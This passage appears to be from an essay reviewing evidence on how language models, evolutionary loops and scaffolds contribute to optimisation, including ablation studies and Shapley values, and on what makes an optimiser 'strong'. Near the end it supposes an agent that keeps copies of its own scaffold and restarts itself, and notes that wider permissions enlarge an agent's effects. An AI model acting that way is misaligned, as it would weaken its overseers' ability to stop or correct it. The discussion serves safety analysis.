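Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, went further by removing the preference for high-scoring parents. They gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. Another method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected some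 of these results.

Other experiments found a larger benefit from the loop. In its own tests, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) did better when it favoured high-scoring parents than when it searched at random. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), the best solution went from meeting 48 per cent of the software requirements to meeting 62 per cent over three rounds of evolution. The paper attributes the whole gain to evolution, but some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, because the comparison was with the best solution from the first round.

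There is less evidence on what happens when the model is removed. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which evolves formulas to fit scientific data, offers a partial test because it keeps the loop and swaps the model. On one simulated oscillator, two larger models each had about a fifth of a small model's error on data like that used in the search, but on a second oscillator, one of the larger models had about 19 times the small model's error.

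*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with and without a language model on an open problem in geometry. The task is to place 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three-dimensional space so that, however you divide them into two groups, the regions the groups span never share a point with whole-number coordinates. The score is the number of these shared points, and a solution must score zero. A simple program that moved one point at a time, and only when the score improved, reached a score of one from 27 of 1,000 starts. Evolutionary search with a language model also reached one but got no lower. Both methods also reached one on a 21-point version in four dimensions.

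The researchers did not give the two methods equal computing time. Nobody knows whether zero is possible. If it isn't, both methods found the best available answer, and their tie doesn't show whether one is better than the other.

People also contribute to these searches. On one of the nine mathematical problems, where lower is better, every method Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. A complete removal test would therefore also remove the expert's formulation of the problem.

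### Where the removal test fails

The test can't show how much each part contributes when a system needs all of them. If an agent can repair a large program only by running tests, removing either the model or the loop reduces its success to almost nothing, so each appears responsible for the whole result.

Parts of a scaffold can also interfere with each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts (tools, memory, reasoning, reflection and planning) with an 8-billion-parameter model. On 100 school mathematics questions, the system scored 24 per cent with all five parts and 42 per cent with all but planning. Without planning, adding reasoning raised the score by 4 percentage points if the system had memory and by 10 if it did not, although 100 questions are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

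One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a part over every possible order of adding the parts. On these questions, the value was 19.4 percentage points for tools and −5.7 for planning. The five values must add up to the full system's score minus the score with no parts. They add up to 24.0, so the system with no parts must have scored about zero, which is surprisingly low for a language model on school mathematics. The stripped version may have lacked something basic, such as a suitable answer format, so the value for tools may be too high.

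How much a part helps also depends on the system it belongs to. In *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), a loop that updates an agent performed worse without planning. It performed worst without verification, which meant that it adopted every update unchecked.

Some systems can't be cleanly separated from their loops. A reasoning model's loop is part of its trained behaviour, and removing a company's employees would leave only its records.

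### What "strong" should mean

The note does not define a strong optimiser. Strength could mean the number of bits, the range of tasks, robustness or the effect on the world, and a system can be strong by one of these measures but weak by another.

Bits measure how unlikely a result was. A chess program that finds the one winning line of play among millions scores highly, but it does nothing outside the game.

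Range is the number of different tasks a system can handle. A thermostat handles one. Evolutionary program search can handle many if someone writes an evaluator for each, while a tool-using agent can often start from a one-sentence description of the task. The model contributes much of this range, since the same short loop can be used to fix code or book trains.

Robustness depends on what someone disturbs. Flint gives the example of a self-driving car that recovers if someone moves it to another street but not if someone alters critical parts of its memory. Similarly, most coding agents can recover if someone deletes a line of the project, but may stop working if someone deletes a line of the scaffold. An agent that kept copies of its scaffold and could restart itself would be much more robust, even if it wrote no better code. However, robustness alone does not make a system a strong optimiser.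 *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions count very simple systems that settle into a stable state, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

A system's effect on the world matters most for safety, and the other measures do not determine it. A search for a new arrangement of circles may achieve many bits of optimisation and change only a text file. An agent that pays an invoice twice loses money, though nothing improbable has happened. The note's claim that strong optimisers tend to have large effects is most plausible for systems that handle many tasks, recover from obstacles and have access to money, computers or people. The scaffold controls much of that access, so expanding a system's permissions can greatly increase its possible effects without any improvement to the model or the search.
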